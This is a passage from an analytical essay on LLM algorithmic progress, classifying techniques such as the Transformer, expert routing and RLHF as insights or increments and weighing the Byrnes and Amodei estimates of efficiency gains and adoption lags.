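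|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no | about 350, grows | a capability | 12 | insight |
| Human-feedback training | no | over 10 on one task | a capability | 55 to 65 | insight (borderline) |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | no | about 10, probably grows | a capability | 29 | insight (borderline) |
| Expert routing | no | 2 to 7, probably grows | money | 41 (research), 67 to 74 (GPT-4) | increment (borderline) |
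| Small experts plus shared ones | no | small | money | 4; 18 outside | increment |
| Chinchilla scaling | no | 3.7, grows | money | 0; 11 outside | increment |
| Pre-normalization | no | 1.9, constant | money | 5 | increment |
| RoPE | no | 1.4, constant | money | 12 | increment |
| SwiGLU | no | 1.2, constant | money | 26 | increment |
| RMSNorm | no | 1.1, constant | money | 26 | increment |
| Query-key normalization | no | not measured | money | about 54 | increment |
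| Muon | no | perhaps 2 | money | 7 | increment |
| mHC | no | not measured | money | up to 5; 7 outside | increment |
| Multi-query attention | no | none, saves memory | money | up to 29 | increment |
| Grouped-query attention | no | none, saves memory | money | 2 | increment |
| Latent attention | no | none, saves memory | money | 0; 14 outside | increment |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | no | not measured | money | 0; up to 11 outside | increment |
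| Kimi Delta Attention | no | not measured | money | 9; 10 outside | increment |
| FlashAttention | yes | none, saves time | money | 9 | increment |
| Multi-token prediction | no | not measured | money | 8 | increment |
| Speculative decoding | yes | none, saves time | money | up to 25 | increment |
| Continuous batching | yes | none | money | 11 (vLLM) | increment |
| Paged memory | yes | none | money | 6 | increment |
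| Prefix caching | yes | none | money | up to 9 | increment |
| Split serving | yes | none | money | about 7 | increment |
| LoRA | no | none, saves memory | money | 0; 36 for a product | increment |
| QLoRA | no | none, saves memory | money | unclear | increment |
| Constitutional AI | no | not measured | money | up to 5 | increment |
| DPO | no | not measured | money | 11 | increment |

The memory-saving forms of attention fit the scheme badly, because gains in training compute don't capture their benefit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts them in a separate category, as the techniques that made long texts practical, and doesn't quantify their benefit. They count as increments here because full attention can still process a long text with enough chips.

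#### Human-feedback training

The fairest baseline for learning from human comparisons is a larger model trained only to imitate good answers. In OpenAI's summarization experiments, a model trained on comparisons outperformed an imitation-only model ten times its size, so the technique counts as a new idea, at least on that task.

The case against classifying reinforcement learning from human preferences as a new idea is that much of the ability was already in the base model, and careful prompting could bring some of it out. The insight is also narrower than the 2017 method, since DPO gets similar results without reinforcement learning, but the idea of learning from comparisons would be hard to replace.

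#### Expert routing

The twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature may be too low. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP. To check this, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. Both models were trained on far more text per parameter than Chinchilla scaling recommends for a dense model, so the test may not show the best each design can achieve.

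Tian's team also found that the gain grows with the training budget, as did Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a gain of about 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP from Krajewski's paper. These results would make expert routing an insight. The theory is also unsettled, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law and leave the exponent unchanged.

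Expert routing still counts as an increment because Meta managed without it, outscoring GPT-4 with the dense Llama 3.1 405B and less than twice the compute. Meta also had 16 months of other improvements to draw on, so this shows only that money and time could replace expert routing, but that is enough to meet the test for an increment.

#### Reasoning

Ho's post cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on GPQA and MATH as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute, which is exactly at the threshold. On harder problems the gain looks larger. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold, and ten times the pre-training compute seems unlikely to have done the same, though nobody has published that experiment.

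The gain probably depends on scale as well. Forethought argues that this kind of reinforcement learning works badly or not at all below a certain size, but admits that the evidence isn't conclusive. Ho similarly thinks that human feedback and reasoning would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

Engineering increments and new ideas overlap most in reasoning. The basic idea was already public, and OpenAI mostly added scale, which would normally count as engineering.

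#### An idea can change class as compute grows

The Transformer would have failed the insight test in a small enough experiment. At 10¹⁵ FLOP it needed only 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM, according to Epoch AI, so an LSTM with ten times the compute would have made up the difference. Chinchilla scaling's gain also grows with scale. It is an increment at 10²² FLOP, but at 10²⁴ the formula gives a gain well above tenfold.

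Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many changes look good in small runs and fail in large ones. Researchers who see only small experiments therefore can't reliably tell whether a technique will work at scale.

### How much compute a discovery takes

Only a few companies could find insights that required huge experiments. Barnett estimated the compute used in the experiments reported in the paper behind each of his 36 techniques. About half used no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. He marks 13 of the 36 as mathematically equivalent reformulations, mostly ways of splitting work across chips. Nine needed almost no computation.

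The Transformer was among the advances that took the least compute. All the models in the 2017 paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on machines with eight P100 chips. Multi-token prediction, an incremental advance, took almost 10,000 times as much. This seems to conflict with Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which reports that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate. Both can be true if finding an improvement and validating it need different amounts of compute. Eight chips were enough to show that the Transformer worked, but not to measure its several-hundredfold advantage over the LSTM.

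Barnett's figures underestimate the compute researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments. Among techniques that needed substantial compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such technique in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Byrnes against Amodei

In his blog post on algorithmic progress, Steven Byrnes uses Gundlach's results to argue that very little of the progress since 2018 came from better learning algorithms. He estimates a total gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, by multiplying a few rough factors. He allows two or three for expert routing, at most 1.5 for the components Gundlach's team tested and their tokenizer estimate together, and two for techniques the team left out.

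Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the figure was "maybe ~4x/year". He described a steady supply of "compute multipliers", most of them around 1.2, some around 2 and a few around 10. Fourfold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes finds that unbelievable and suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because the chips have to communicate more, and then recovers it with better software, Amodei might count the recovery as a multiplier even though the chips run no more efficiently than before.

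Some evidence in the comments supports Byrnes on this point. One commenter collected figures on how much of the chips' maximum speed training runs achieved. The share was 30% in a 2019 test on one chip and between 38% and 55% in later large runs on thousands of chips, less than a twofold gain in about six years.

The same commenter thinks Byrnes's tenfold estimate is far too low, because Gundlach's team tested only six of more than 40 changes and Muon alone might be worth a factor of two. Gundlach's team replied that the paper stops in 2023 and that newer techniques such as latent attention, Muon and reinforcement learning are important but outside its scope. Another commenter objected that human feedback and reasoning should count, since a small model with them can match a larger one without them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does count post-training,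 and finds that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

Amodei's figure is less strange if it describes only the current rate. He also mentioned his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. If the rate rose steadily from that to fourfold by 2025, the total over the five years would be about 120-fold. Byrnes doubts this reading because he would expect the easy improvements to have come first.

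Byrnes's own check doesn't give a much lower total. Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat trains a model as good as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimizations and 8 for better data. Without the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold in seven years. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they are not measurements. But they suggest that much of his disagreement with Amodei is about what counts as an algorithm, with data as the largest item in dispute.

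Ho's best guess is that software improvements of all kinds, including post-training, add up to a tenfold gain each year, with a range of 2 to 50. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a gain of about a millionfold, although the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks most of the gain must have come from better training text, including text written by other models.

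### Do increments spread faster than insights?

The Transformer is the least disputed insight in the table, and it spread quickly. Google researchers published it on 12 June 2017. OpenAI used it in the first GPT in June 2018, and Google used it in BERT that October. In October 2019, 28 months after the paper, Google announced that its search engine was using BERT. By 2020 the leading language models were all Transformers. By contrast, RMSNorm, a change of a few lines of code that saves 9% of the compute, took 26 months to reach its first leading model.

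A fair comparison has to leave out recent techniques, since long lags have not had time to occur among them. The table has ten increments and three insights published before July 2022. If LoRA's lag is measured to Apple's product, Chinchilla scaling's to Meta's LLaMA and expert routing's to GShard, the median lag is 26 months for the increments and 29 for the insights. Increments seem fast almost entirely because of those published since then. All of these with a known date of first use were in use within a year, except perhaps speculative decoding. The table has no insights from the same period to compare them with.

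The thirteen cases are enough to refute the strong form of the claim, since insights don't always take years and increments don't always take months, as query-key normalization shows. But they can't settle whether one kind is typically faster. If expert routing counts as an insight, the median for insights rises from 29 months to 35, or to 42 if expert routing's lag is measured to GPT-4, while the median for increments stays at 26. Changing that one disputed label is therefore enough to make insights look typically slower. The choice of starting dates is also debatable, and the table includes only techniques that succeeded.

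The size of a technique's benefit may predict how quickly it reaches frontier systems better than the type of technique does. Among the four architectural changes that Gundlach's team measured, the lag gets shorter as the gain gets larger. Pre-normalization (1.87) took 5 months and rotary embedding (1.44) took 12, while SwiGLU (1.17) and RMSNorm (1.09) both took 26. But four data points are weak evidence, and expert routing is an exception, since it took years despite offering at least a twofold gain.

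### Two readings of the same record

Two commenters on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* drew opposite conclusions from the finding that two changes produced most of the gains. One took it as a sign that better software without more compute would bring only modest progress. The other replied that if two changes did that much, nobody can know what a third would do.

Some people expect a missing insight to take many years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that new technologies take far longer to mature and spread than their supporters expect. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that fixing what current systems lack, such as the ability to keep learning, would take about a decade. Human-feedback training, expert routing and reasoning are examples in their favor, since each took between two and six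 years to get from a paper to a leading product.

The strongest objection is that those techniques were delayed mostly by the lack of things that now exist. Human feedback and reasoning needed good base models, and expert routing needed software, text and large training runs. All of these would already be in place for an insight published today. The insight might also be easier to spot. Forethought points out that a technique whose gain grows with scale becomes more obvious as compute grows, so even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin today. Adoption lags also can't support the claim that an insight will take long to find, because they are measured from publication.

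Byrnes, by contrast, expects a sudden jump to superintelligence if a new paradigm replaces language models. He thinks researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency an approach allows, and that the small gains since the Transformer fit this pattern. He also thinks the paradigm he has in mind would need little compute and no large body of training text, so researchers could test and improve it much faster.

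But even with the Transformer, developers did not get close to the limit quickly. They followed Kaplan's advice for about two years before DeepMind corrected it, and engineers were still fixing expert routing five years after the 2017 paper. Byrnes replies, correctly, that the Kaplan error did little harm until training runs became very large, but this means that nobody knew the best recipe until somebody could afford to look for it. Most of the Transformer's advantage also appeared only as companies spent years buying more chips. A new paradigm whose advantage also depended on more chips would be delayed in the same way. Byrnes avoids this conclusion only by assuming that his paradigm needs little compute, which no one can check before somebody finds it. He himself says that the history of language models isn't "terribly strong evidence either way".
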